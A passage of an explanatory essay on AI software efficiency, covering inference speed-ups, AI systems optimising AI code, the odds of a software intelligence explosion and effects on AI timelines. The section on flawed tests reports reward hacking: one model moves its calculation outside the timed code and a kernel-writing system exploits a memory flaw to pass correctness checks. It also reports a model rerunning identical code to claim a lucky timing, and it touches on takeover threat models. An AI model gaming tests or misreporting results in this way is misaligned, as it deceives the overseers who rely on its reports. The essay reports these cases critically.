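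For example, the large model might give "cat" a probability of 60% and "dog" 40%, while the small model gives them 80% and 20%. The program accepts "dog" whenever the small model drafts it, and accepts "cat" three times out of four, so "cat" appears 60% of the time. In the remaining 20% of cases it replaces "cat" with "dog", which brings "dog" to 40%, so both probabilities match the large model's exactly. A bad small model therefore reduces the speedup but doesn't make the answers worse.

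Leviathan and colleagues measured a speed-up of 2 to 3 times from speculative decoding on T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion weights. *Unlocking Efficiency in Large Language Model Inference* (2024) reports that their method ran Vicuna, a model with 33 billion weights, 1.3 to 1.8 times faster than ordinary decoding, and that a newer method called EAGLE ran it 2.1 to 2.8 times faster. Erdil estimates that speculative decoding roughly doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at about the same cost per token. A new generation of Nvidia GPUs raises speed at a fixed cost by about 25%, so matching that doubling would take about three generations.

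The method does require more arithmetic. In the example above, the large model processes five tokens to produce 3.4, which is about 50% more work per token. With large batches, the arithmetic units are already busy, so the extra work slows generation. Models with sparse experts also gain less, because the drafted tokens may need additional experts.

Many newer models have a built-in drafter, called multi-token prediction, which uses extra output layers to predict several tokens ahead. Patel and colleagues found that at 150 tokens a second per user, it cut the cost of running DeepSeek R1 on Nvidia's GB300 from $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens. This 21-fold saving is far larger than the number of tokens per pass can explain directly. The likely reason is that without drafts, the system reaches 150 tokens a second only with tiny batches. If each pass yields two or three tokens, it can take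 two or three times as long, which leaves time to serve many more users in each batch.

### Measured gains on unchanged chips

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, regularly measures how fast different chips run openly available models. Its benchmark, InferenceX (formerly InferenceMAX), repeats the tests when the software changes. Some of the gains in throughput per GPU are enormous, but others are zero:

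| Model | Chip | Period | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Nvidia H200 | October 2025 to February 2026 | None |
| DeepSeek R1 | Nvidia B200 | October 2025 to February 2026 | Up to 2 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nvidia B200 | April to June 2026 | 1.7 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nvidia GB300 | April to June 2026 | 5 times |
| Kimi K2.5 | AMD MI355X | 25 days | 7.7 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AMD MI355X | 26 days in April and May 2026 | 110 times |

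The 110-fold gain started from a program that barely worked. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that AMD's chip initially produced only one or two tokens a second per user. Much of the program used slow general-purpose routines, and it could not yet handle the model's 4-bit weights. Engineers replaced these routines one by one. SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* reports that throughput rose from 20 to 2,256 tokens a second per GPU, while each user's speed rose only from 2.4 to 9.4 tokens a second.

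For Kimi K2.5, SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX* lists a larger gain in speed per user (up to 15-fold) than in throughput, so the relative size of the two gains varies from case to case.

The software for DeepSeek V4 Pro worked on Nvidia's chips from the first day, so there was less to gain. The B200's 1.7-fold improvement is for a constant speed of 50 tokens a second per user. PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek-V4 on GB300 with SGLang* reports that, at about the same speed per user, the GB300's throughput rose from 2,200 to 11,200 tokens a second per GPU. Part of this gain came from multi-token prediction, which was not available for the model on launch day. NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference* reports that, in a separate industry benchmark, Nvidia and its partner Nebius ran DeepSeek R1 2.77 times faster per GPU than six months earlier on the same GB300 hardware.

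At the current rate estimated by Epoch AI, a 2.77-fold gain equals about 2.5 years of progress in hardware price-performance. The same gain can't be assumed for further half-years, since the H200 did not improve at all. According to Patel and colleagues, its software was already close to the chip's theoretical peak. A 110-fold gain would equal more than 11 years of hardware progress, but it mainly reflects a poor first version.

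The comparison also depends on the speed per user. Patel and colleagues found that Nvidia's newest systems produced 9.7 times as many tokens per dollar as the previous generation at 40 tokens a second per user, and 65 times as many at 116. The older chips could barely reach the higher speed, which made their tokens very expensive. These figures combine the effects of newer chips and lower precision, so they don't measure hardware gains alone.

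New models and chips keep creating opportunities for such improvements. Within one week in August 2026, a software update changed which of two chips was the better value for DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*.

Faster software can also produce wrong results without anyone noticing. One of Nvidia's programs could only handle layers 4,096 numbers wide, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's are 7,168 wide. Shan and colleagues report that Nvidia engineers removed the check that had stopped the program from running. It then ran without crashing but produced invalid text, and nobody noticed for about a week. InferenceX now tests accuracy as well as speed, but mostly with easy mathematics problems, which could miss a small loss of quality.

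### Paying for speed

A company that runs a model can also make it answer faster by serving fewer users at once and giving each more of the hardware. Moderate speed-ups are fairly cheap, but the last factor of two is very expensive. In Erdil's model, a good compromise for DeepSeek-V3 is 116 tokens a second at $1.10 per million tokens, with 247 users sharing 54 H100s. The fastest possible setup reaches 215 tokens a second, but it serves a single user on 14 GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, it costs about $36 per million tokens, 33 times as much.

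Anthropic's "fast mode" for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in early 2026, was about 2.5 times faster than the normal version and cost 6 to 12 times as much. Some users suspected new chips, but Patel and colleagues argue that smaller batches on the same chips could explain it. The trade-off was similar for DeepSeek R1 on Nvidia's B200, where raising the speed from 50 to 125 tokens a second raised the cost from $0.56 to about $4 per million tokens. Because DeepSeek R1 is a different model, this makes the explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it.

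Such prices make sense if customers value speed highly. Erdil found that 2024 prices fit the assumption that a token's value grows with roughly the cube of its speed. A 2.5-fold speed-up would then make a token worth about 16 times as much, which exceeds the price increase for fast mode. Patel and colleagues describe a coding agent (an AI system that writes and tests programs) that uses a rack of GPUs worth $3.3 million. If the agent takes 2.5 times as long, the company needs 2.5 times as many racks to do the same work, which costs almost $5 million more. The example assumes that the racks stand idle whenever the agent is writing.

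Better software can improve the trade-off, as speculative decoding does. In *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?*, Shan, Nishball and Quilici (2026) ask whether TileRT, a program for ordinary Nvidia GPUs, can compete with chips designed for very fast answers. TileRT combines a prefill engine built for high throughput with a decoding engine built for speed.

### Special chips and diffusion models

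Some chip designers get around the bandwidth limit by keeping the weights in SRAM, a type of fast memory on the chip itself. The Groq chips Erdil examined could read up to 80 terabytes a second, about 24 times as much as an H100. But each held only about 230 megabytes, so a 70-gigabyte model would need more than 300 of them. They produced answers only 2 to 3 times faster than the fastest service on Nvidia GPUs, which supports Erdil's view that communication delays matter more than bandwidth at high speeds.

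Nvidia has since acquired Groq's technology, and the newer Groq 3 LPX is much faster. Jon Peddie Research's *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens a second, or about 0.3 milliseconds per token, on Gemma 4 31B with a 100,000-token prompt. Nvidia explains that the software plans in advance when each chip sends and receives data, so the chips spend less time waiting for each other. The software is part of the gain, but it relies on chips designed for this kind of scheduling.

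Gemma 4 31B is also a fairly small model. Erdil finds that on GPUs, speed is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of weights. If the same holds for these chips, a model ten times larger would run at about 1,100 tokens a second.

Diffusion language models start with a blank or random passage and revise many tokens in each round, instead of adding one token at a time. A model that needs 50 rounds to write 1,000 tokens produces an average of 20 tokens per round. This works on ordinary GPUs, but each round computes over the whole passage, so it helps less when batches are large. Unlike speculative decoding, it also does not reproduce the output of an existing model, so developers have to show separately that the answers are as good. The two methods can be combined, as in DFlash, which uses a diffusion model as the drafter and is cited in *Speculative Speculative Decoding*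 (2026).

### Tokens per second is not thinking speed

Different models need very different numbers of tokens for the same task. A model that writes 200 tokens a second but needs 10,000 takes 50 seconds, while one that writes 50 a second but needs only 1,000 takes 20. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so even when the answers are identical, the model that writes more tokens per second may not finish first.

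Writing more tokens does not always improve the answer. *The Price of Reasoning* (2026) tested reasoning in machine translation and found that the extra tokens raised the cost substantially, while the translations scored about one percentage point lower. On harder tasks, the extra tokens can be worthwhile. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) compares models by the expected cost of a correct solution, which is the cost of one attempt divided by the probability that it succeeds. By this measure, reasoning models were the cheapest choice for complex quantitative problems, despite their higher cost per token.

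The same calculation works for time, provided the user can recognise a correct answer. A model that takes 20 seconds and succeeds 20% of the time needs 100 seconds per correct answer on average, while one that takes 60 seconds and succeeds 90% of the time needs about 67.

An AI agent may spend much of its time on a task doing things other than writing. In the real coding sessions that SemiAnalysis uses for its newer tests, the median request to DeepSeek V4 had 88,000 tokens of input but only 413 tokens of output. At 50 tokens a second, writing 413 tokens takes about 8 seconds. Writing ten times faster would save more than 7 of those seconds but would not shorten the time for reading the input or running the code.

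## AI systems that speed up AI code, and whether the gains compound

Human programmers found nearly all the speed-ups described so far. AI systems now do some of this work, including on the code that trains and runs AI systems. If a better AI finds the next improvement sooner, software progress could accelerate without new chips.

### AlphaEvolve: 23% of a kernel, 1% of a training run

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a coding agent from Google DeepMind that improves programs by trial and error. Language models propose changes, an automatic test scores each new version, and an evolutionary algorithm picks which versions to change or combine next. The method only works on tasks where a computer can score the result, so it is well suited to making code faster.

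Google Cloud reports that AlphaEvolve made an important kernel in Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The kernel multiplies large matrices in blocks, and AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing the blocks than the one Google's experts had designed.

Amdahl's law explains why total training time fell by so much less than the kernel's own running time. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast saves 1 − 1/1.23, or 18.7%, of its own running time. If that saves 1% of the whole run, the kernel took up about 5% of it (0.01/0.187), so even an infinitely fast kernel would have cut training time by only about 5%. AlphaEvolve would need about 69 successive savings of 1% to halve the training time.

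A 1% saving is still worth a lot of money to a company that spends billions on computing, but it equals only about nine days of hardware progress at the current rate estimated by Epoch AI. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average.

Gains on individual pieces of code can be larger. Google DeepMind (2025) reported a speed-up of up to 32.5% for an implementation of FlashAttention, in code that compilers (programs that translate code into machine instructions) usually optimise heavily already. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed results from other companies. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, sped up the training and running of its models of atomic forces about fourfold.

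These outside results equal about 1.7 and 3.4 years of hardware progress. Google DeepMind does not describe the starting programs, but the most likely reason for the difference is that Google's engineers had already tuned Gemini's code much more thoroughly. Likewise, the largest speed-ups from the early GPU ports came from the weakest baselines.

AlphaEvolve also saves engineers' time. It took two days to find better rules for what to keep in a cache, a task that had taken people months. One of its circuit designs went into Google's next generation of TPUs, though that gain won't come until the new chips are available.

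### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that yields much larger speedups. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The new model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again.

The table combines these results with the more precise ones in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document on the model's abilities and risks:

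| Model | Date | Average speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | about 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | early 2026 | 34 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 52 |

A skilled human would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold gain as a real-world training speed-up, because the size of the gain depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. In the nanoGPT speedrun, contestants needed two years to make a reasonably well-tuned program 35 times faster, so a 52-fold gain suggests that the starting code was slow. Large training runs have much less room for improvement, since they already use 20% to 70% of their chips' peak rate.

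The comparison between models is more informative, since they all started from the same code, but it does not show how much human work a 52-fold speed-up is worth. In another Anthropic test, where the model optimises a kernel, Anthropic equates a 4-fold speed-up with one hour of expert work, 200-fold with eight hours, and 300-fold with 40 hours. Going from one hour to eight multiplies the speed-up by 50, whereas the next 32 hours multiply it by only 1.5.

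How much a model speeds up code also depends on its scaffold, the program through which it runs code and uses tools. On the kernel task, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a 190-fold speed-up with the standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one. The latter was more than the 399-fold speed-up Mythos Preview reached with the standard scaffold.

### How a flawed test produces false speed-ups

An AI system that tries to get the highest score will also find ways to get it without doing the work. In some attempts at the training-code task, Mythos Preview moved the whole calculation into a function that ran outside the timed part of the program, so the timed part only had to look up the result. Anthropic checked the records of all attempts, excluded those that involved cheating, and had people review the highest scores.

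In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes GPU kernels, and claimed that it made common operations 10 to 100 times faster. Outside programmers soon found that some of the fastest kernels did not work properly. Sakana AI then acknowledged that its system had exploited a flaw in how the test handled memory, which let it get around the correctness check.

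Sakana AI took its tasks from KernelBench, a set of 250 that Ouyang, Guo and colleagues published in 2025. In each task, a model receives a PyTorch program and has to write kernels that produce the same results faster. KernelBench measures the share of tasks on which the new code is both correct and faster than the original by a chosen factor, so if the correctness check is faulty, a broken program can be scored as a record speedup.

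Comparing a claimed speed-up with the chip's peak rate catches many of these errors, because no correct kernel can exceed that rate.

Small false gains are harder to spot. In one session, a user asked Mythos Preview to speed up a program. After the model had finished optimising, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code to get a lucky measurement. The program typically took 7.58 microseconds, but the model recorded a run of 7.473 microseconds as its new best. This 1.4% difference is larger than the share of Gemini's training time that AlphaEvolve saved, so gains of that size are weak evidence of a real speedup without careful repeated measurements.

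*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao et al., 2025) starts AI agents from real code, the program behind one nanoGPT record, and tests whether they can match the next record. The agents struggled to reproduce improvements that humans had already made, even with detailed hints. They used models from early 2025, and the results of Anthropic's task suggest that newer models would do much better.

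### When improvements compound

When an AI system finds a way to make AI code faster, the same chips can run more copies of it, and these copies can do more research to find further speed-ups. But the easiest improvements usually come first, so each further gain takes more research than the last. Which effect is stronger depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

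Let A be software efficiency, measured here by how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run, and let R be all the research effort so far. Then A is proportional to R^r, and doubling A requires R to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). If AI systems do all the research, doubling A also doubles the amount of research done per month. Each doubling of A therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. With r = 0.5, every doubling needs four times as much effort as the last, but only twice as many researchers are available, so it takes twice as long. With r = 2, it needs 1.41 times as much effort, and twice as many researchers finish it in 0.71 times the time.

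If the first doubling takes six months, the later ones take:

| r | Second doubling (months) | Fifth doubling (months) | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 96 | 511 years |
| 0.8 | 7.1 | 12 | 12 years |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 | 3.8 | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 4.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 years |

Ten doublings are a gain of about 1,000-fold. If r is above 1, progress keeps accelerating on the same chips, which is called a software intelligence explosion. If r is below 1, progress slows, though a value just below 1 still allows large gains within a few years.

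For any r above 1, the formula implies infinitely many doublings in a finite time, about 20 months for r = 2. That is impossible because no calculation can take zero operations, so r must eventually fall below 1. The important question is how much software improves before then.

### Estimates of r

Greenblatt and Mallen discuss in an online post whether AI could become powerful enough to take over without a huge increase in chip production. They use "software-only singularity" to mean that progress accelerates solely because AI systems contribute labour to AI software development. In the comments, Greenblatt put the probability that this is feasible at roughly 50%.

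He started from recent trends. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been falling 3- to 4-fold a year. Meanwhile, developers' hardware had grown about 4-fold a year and their research labour about 2-fold, after adjusting for quality. He counted the second figure as 1.6-fold, because hiring twice as many people helps less than making everyone twice as fast. From guesses and a few poll questions, he estimated that researchers would work 2.5 times slower with a tenth of the compute. Since 10^0.4 is about 2.5, this gives

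research input = compute^0.4 × labour^0.6

Another participant corrected an error in Greenblatt's first calculation. In the corrected version, research input grows by 4^0.4 × 1.6^0.6, or 2.3-fold a year, which is 1.2 doublings. Software efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year, or 1.8 doublings, so it doubles 1.5 times for each doubling of total input. But if the stock of chips is fixed, only labour can grow, and doubling labour adds only 0.6 doublings of input. The relevant value of r is therefore 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9.

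This is so close to 1 that small changes in the assumptions reverse the conclusion:

| Changed assumption | r |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9 |
| Efficiency grows 2-fold a year | 0.5 |
| Efficiency grows 4-fold a year | 1.0 |
| Efficiency grows 10-fold a year | 1.7 |
| Researchers would be 3 times slower with a tenth of the compute | 0.7 |
| Each doubling of training efficiency is worth two doublings of research labour | 1.8 |

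Estimates of yearly progress in training efficiency range from about 2-fold to 20-fold, and that uncertainty alone means r could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.1.

The last row reflects an argument by Tom Davidson, whose model of AI progress Greenblatt drew on. A developer can use better training methods to make a smarter model, and one smarter researcher can contribute more than several ordinary ones. Davidson started from computer vision, where training efficiency had doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. To allow for smarter models, he multiplied this by 2, which falls between estimates of about 1.7 from small machine learning experiments and about 2.5 from studies of human productivity. This gave 2.8.

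Davidson then raised the figure to about 4 to account for improvements made after the main training, such as better prompting, and lowered it to about 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing. He also noted that researchers had kept gaining access to more hardware, and that each increase had made new algorithms possible. With a fixed stock of chips, these easy improvements would run out. After further deductions, his central estimate was only slightly above 1. He and Daniel Eth developed the argument in a 2025 report, which concluded that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns.

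Davidson's adjustments are as large as the measured value they start from, so the estimate depends mostly on judgement. Under both approaches, r is probably not far from 1, but they don't provide strong evidence on whether it is above or below 1.

### Do experiments need more chips?

A commenter under Greenblatt and Mallen's post objected that AI has advanced through growth in all its inputs together, including chips, spending and algorithmic progress. The commenter argued that hardware production has always grown more slowly than algorithms have improved, and that the historical trend already reflects this, so there is no reason to expect algorithms to suddenly pull further ahead of hardware.

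However, the trend does not test the feedback loop, because better software would increase the number of AI researchers but does not increase the number of human ones. We also cannot learn from the past what happens when labour grows a thousandfold while the number of chips stays the same, which is a serious problem for both sides.

Greenblatt's formula assumes that more labour can always make up for a lack of compute, though less and less efficiently. With 1,000 times as much labour, research input would rise 63-fold (1,000^0.6). But suppose half of a project's time goes to thinking and programming and half to waiting for experiments. If AI systems did the thinking and programming instantly and the experiments took as long as before, the project would be finished only twice as fast.

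Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from leading AI companies to estimate how well labour can replace compute. In the basic version of their model, the two replaced each other easily, but extra labour could hardly make up for missing compute once the model accounted for the need to run experiments close to the size of the largest AI models.

Researchers can reduce the need for compute by choosing experiments more carefully, stopping failing ones early, and running small experiments instead of large ones. More efficient code also lets the same chips run more experiments. Davidson also replies that the largest experiments have grown along with the supply of chips, so researchers have never been able to run many of them, and that progress was fast anyway.

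Small experiments can mislead, though, by hiding the value of algorithms that help mainly in large runs or by making a method look better than it is at full size. In an experiment from April 2026, Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and what the stronger model achieves when trained on correct answers, using 800 hours of total work and about $18,000 of compute. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. However, Anthropic reports that the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to its full-size models.

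Compute bottlenecks seem to me the strongest reason to doubt a long software intelligence explosion, but they do not rule out a short one.

 

### Diminishing returns

Philosophers have debated a more ambitious version of the idea, in which AI quickly becomes orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that its defenders have not justified the growth it requires. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but to less than one by the 2000s. AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

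His example from computing is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip research fell 18-fold, and the industry kept up the pace only by greatly increasing its research effort.

The same numbers give an estimate of r for chips. If productivity fell 18-fold while progress stayed steady, research effort must have grown about 18-fold, or 4.2 doublings. The number of transistors doubled about 21 times over those 43 years, so r was roughly five doublings of output per doubling of effort, far above 1. Returns can therefore diminish severely and still be high enough for a feedback loop to accelerate. Chips never had such a loop, because better chips did not do the research themselves and factories took years to build.

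Thorstad's argument is stronger for long periods of growth, because even a slow decline in research productivity adds up over many rounds of improvement. If r starts at 1.5 and falls by 0.1 with each doubling of efficiency, it reaches 1 after five doublings, when software is 32 times more efficient. Progress would then begin to slow. Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge, so his argument is compatible with a short burst of rapid progress.

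He also notes that performance tends to grow much more slowly than computing power. In chess and Go, exponential increases in computing have produced only linear gains in Elo rating. This conflicts with Davidson's assumption that doubling training efficiency is worth more than doubling the number of researchers. Elo points are not a natural unit of research ability, so the chess data don't show whether the assumption is wrong. But if each doubling of efficiency were worth only half a doubling of research labour, the corrected version of Greenblatt's calculation would give an r of 0.45, and the loop would soon die out.

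### Is the loop already running?

AI systems speed up some of the work at AI companies. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer at Anthropic merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and not their value. In March 2026, it asked 130 employees in its research teams to compare their output with Mythos Preview to what they would produce without any AI. The median answer was about 4 times as much, and Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

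Faster coding has already shifted the bottleneck to other work. Anthropic's engineers now struggle to review all the code that Claude writes, and its staff have far more ideas than they can pursue. If AI makes half of a researcher's work 4 times faster, the researcher becomes only 1.6 times faster overall. By Greenblatt's formula, that multiplies research input by just 1.3 if compute stays the same.

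Choosing what to work on may be one of the remaining bottlenecks. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked Claude models to suggest the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how each session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, and Opus 4.5's 51% of the time. In 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

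Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research enough to fit roughly two years of progress into one. Doubling each researcher's output would not be enough, because compute would stay the same and extra research effort brings diminishing returns. In April 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not reached the threshold. The model's abilities had improved faster than the earlier trend, but Anthropic attributed this to causes other than AI doing the research.

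That conclusion relies heavily on the company's own judgement. Mythos Preview exceeded the top human scores on all of Anthropic's automated research tasks, so these tests could no longer show that it was below the threshold. Anthropic instead judged the model by its daily work, where it invented facts and failed to check its claims. One of 18 employees surveyed thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer.

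Progress could also speed up greatly without a self-sustaining loop. Greenblatt and Mallen point out that automating research might give software a one-time boost before returns diminish again, and that this could be enough to reach very powerful AI. They also consider progress from better algorithms or from buying more existing chips. Assuming that AI surpasses top human experts before 2040, they think there is about a 60% chance that developers will build AI capable of taking over before using AI to expand chip production more than tenfold.

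## What sudden speed gains imply for timelines

A tenfold gain in software efficiency could bring powerful AI closer by almost seven years or by less than one, depending on how fast everything else improves. Forecasters usually estimate this using effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips supply twice as much effective compute.

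### How far a gain moves the date

Suppose the largest training run uses E0 of effective compute today, this amount grows g-fold a year, and AI gains some important ability once it reaches a threshold E*. The number of years until then is

t = ln(E* / E0) / ln g

A one-off k-fold gain replaces E0 with k × E0, which brings the date forward by

ln k / ln g

years. The threshold cancels out. This is convenient because nobody knows how much compute powerful AI will need, and the shift is the same whether the answer is 100 times today's amount or a million times.

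| One-off gain | Years saved if g = 1.4 | If g = 5 | If g = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.1 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 10-fold | 6.8 | 1.4 | 0.85 |
| 20-fold | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 100-fold | 13.7 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

If budgets stay constant and only the price of chips improves, effective compute grows roughly 1.4-fold a year. The largest training runs have grown about 5-fold a year because companies also spend more, and a 3-fold yearly improvement in algorithms raises the growth in effective compute to about 15-fold. A 20-fold speed-up like that of the cortex simulation equals about nine years of growth at the 1.4-fold rate, but a gain of that size in training frontier models would bring an arrival date forward by only about one year.

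The formula assumes constant growth, but a sudden gain saves more time if growth is about to slow. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 times today's level, and effective compute grows 15-fold a year for two years, then 1.4-fold a year because spending and software both stall. Without a sudden gain, AI reaches the threshold after 6.4 years. With a tenfold gain today, it gets there in 1.7 years, before the slowdown. The gain therefore saves 4.7 years, compared with 0.85 years if growth had stayed at 15-fold.

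The factor k must also measure how much faster the best available way of doing the whole job has become. AMD's chip became 110 times faster at running DeepSeek V4 Pro, but Nvidia's chips already ran the model well, so the best available speed hardly changed. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which brings a projected date forward by 1.4 days if effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Faster ways of running finished models, such as speculative decoding, save training compute only where the model generates much of its own training data.

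A lasting change in the growth rate affects timelines far more than a one-off gain. Doubling software efficiency once saves about three months at g = 15. If software improved 6-fold every year instead of 3-fold, g would rise to 30 and a threshold ten years away would be reached in eight.

### Counting the same gain twice

These shifts apply only to gains that the forecast did not already include. Forecasters measure growth over years in which programmers invented new optimisers, moved work to better chips and rewrote slow kernels. A forecast that extrapolates this growth already includes more gains of this kind, even if nobody knows yet what they will be. A forecaster who then adds the latest gain counts it twice.

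Only the surprise should move the date. If the trend includes s-fold software progress a year, and one year brings a k-fold gain instead, the shift is

ln(k / s) / ln g

For k = 10, s = 3 and g = 15, the date comes 0.44 years earlier instead of 0.85. If software normally improves 10-fold a year, as Ho guesses, a year with a 10-fold gain does not change the date. With s = 3, a year with only a 2-fold gain would delay the date by about two months.

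The same gain can also be counted in both the hardware and the software estimate. Using 8-bit numbers raises the peak rate listed on a chip's specification sheet, so a hardware trend based on these sheets includes the gain. Someone who compares training times before and after the switch may credit the same gain to software.

Software gains expressed as "years of progress" also need careful reading, because the figure describes how large the gains are, not how long they would take. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that software could still become 10^6 to 10^16 times more efficient after AI has automated AI research. It equates this with 6 to 16 years of AI progress, because effective compute for training has recently grown about 10-fold a year. But part of that growth came from more and better chips. If software alone improved 3-fold a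 year, the same gains would take 13 to 34 years.

### Software in forecasting models

In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a forecast based on how much compute it would take to train AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people). The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that she converted expected algorithmic progress into equivalent increases in training compute. Her median date for AGI was 2050.

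Such forecasts are sensitive to the assumed rate of software progress. In image recognition, algorithmic efficiency grew about 1.7-fold a year up to 2019. Multiplied by 5-fold annual growth in training compute, this gives combined growth of 8.5-fold a year. A threshold ten years away at that rate would be 7.9 years away if software improved 3-fold a year.

Two later models, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, use Cotra's method to estimate the compute requirement but also model how AI speeds up AI research. They divide the research into many tasks and estimate how much effective compute must grow for AI to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. As AI automates more tasks, research speeds up and software improves, which raises effective compute and lets AI automate still more.

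To convert research into software progress, both use a semi-endogenous growth model, a type of equation from economics in which each improvement makes the next one harder to find. In a simple version, software efficiency S changes at the rate

dS/dt = R × S^(1 − β)

where R is research effort and β describes how quickly improvements get harder. The percentage growth of S is R / S^β. With β = 1, software that is ten times better needs ten times as much research for the same percentage gain.

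The advantage from a sudden gain fades in such a model. Suppose β = 1, and research effort and software efficiency both triple every year. A lucky discovery then makes software ten times as efficient overnight. Compared with what it would have been without the discovery, software is 4 times as efficient after one year, 2 times after two years, and 1.3 times after three.

Whether this is realistic depends on where the gain came from. Moving a program to a new chip does not use up ideas for better training methods, so those methods could keep improving at the old pace and the tenfold advantage would last. More efficient software can also help AI do more research, which could preserve or even enlarge the advantage.

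The AI Futures Project's model calculates research effort by multiplying the rate at which researchers can run experiments by their "research taste", meaning how well they choose which experiments to run. Faster code lets them run more experiments but does not improve their choices.

### Shulman and Sandberg's argument

In all these models, better software can make up for a lack of hardware, and more hardware for worse software. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined an older kind of forecast that treats the two separately:

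1. Within several decades, cheap computers will have more processing power than the human brain.
2. Once they do, researchers will probably write the software for human-level AI within about two decades.
3. So human-level AI will probably exist before 2060.

Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of their talk, notes that critics usually attack the second step, because people can own a powerful computer without knowing how to program it. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown about a billionfold and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, but AI had improved far less. Sandberg suggests that progress may depend on rare insights and on experiments that must be done in sequence. He doubts that 10,000 researchers could achieve in one year what 1,000 achieve in ten.

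Shulman and Sandberg then ask how much spare computing power there will be when someone builds the first human-level AI.

If hardware is the bottleneck, researchers know how to build the AI before they have the hardware to run it. They build it as soon as the largest machine is barely big enough, which leaves no capacity for more copies. The AI can contribute to research, but at first its contribution grows only as fast as the hardware does.

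If software is the bottleneck, computers become powerful enough for human-level AI before researchers find the missing ideas, and they keep improving during the search. By the time researchers find those ideas, the available hardware far exceeds what one human-level AI needs. This surplus is called a hardware overhang. Developers can immediately use it to run many copies of the AI, or a faster or larger version, so the AI's influence can grow very suddenly.

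On this view, human-level AI arrives when both the hardware and the software are ready. If the software comes Y years after the hardware, and affordable computing power grows h-fold a year, the overhang is h^Y. A ten-year wait at 1.4-fold growth produces an overhang of 29, enough to run 29 copies instead of one. A k-fold speed-up therefore brings human-level AI closer only if hardware is the bottleneck. If ideas are the bottleneck, the date stays the same and the overhang becomes k times larger.

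Sandberg concludes that optimists about software should expect an early and fairly gradual transition, while pessimists should expect a late and abrupt one. He finds it hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth transition. He considers an abrupt transition more dangerous because most societies would be unprepared and developers would have little time to make the AI safe.

The argument's weakest assumption is that researchers either have the software or don't. If they can reach the same ability with worse software and more hardware, they will build an inefficient version as soon as the largest machines can run it. Even a late transition could then be smooth, because the first version would already need most of the available hardware. A large overhang requires an ability that the old software could not have provided on any affordable machine.

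Chess comes close to this. Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, would have needed tens of millions of times more computing power to match a modern program.

### Does current AI leave an overhang?

Current practice mostly resembles the case where hardware is the bottleneck. AI companies train their leading models on very large clusters and keep buying more chips. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* argues that if extra hardware produces large gains, developers will already be using huge amounts of it by the time they reach AGI.

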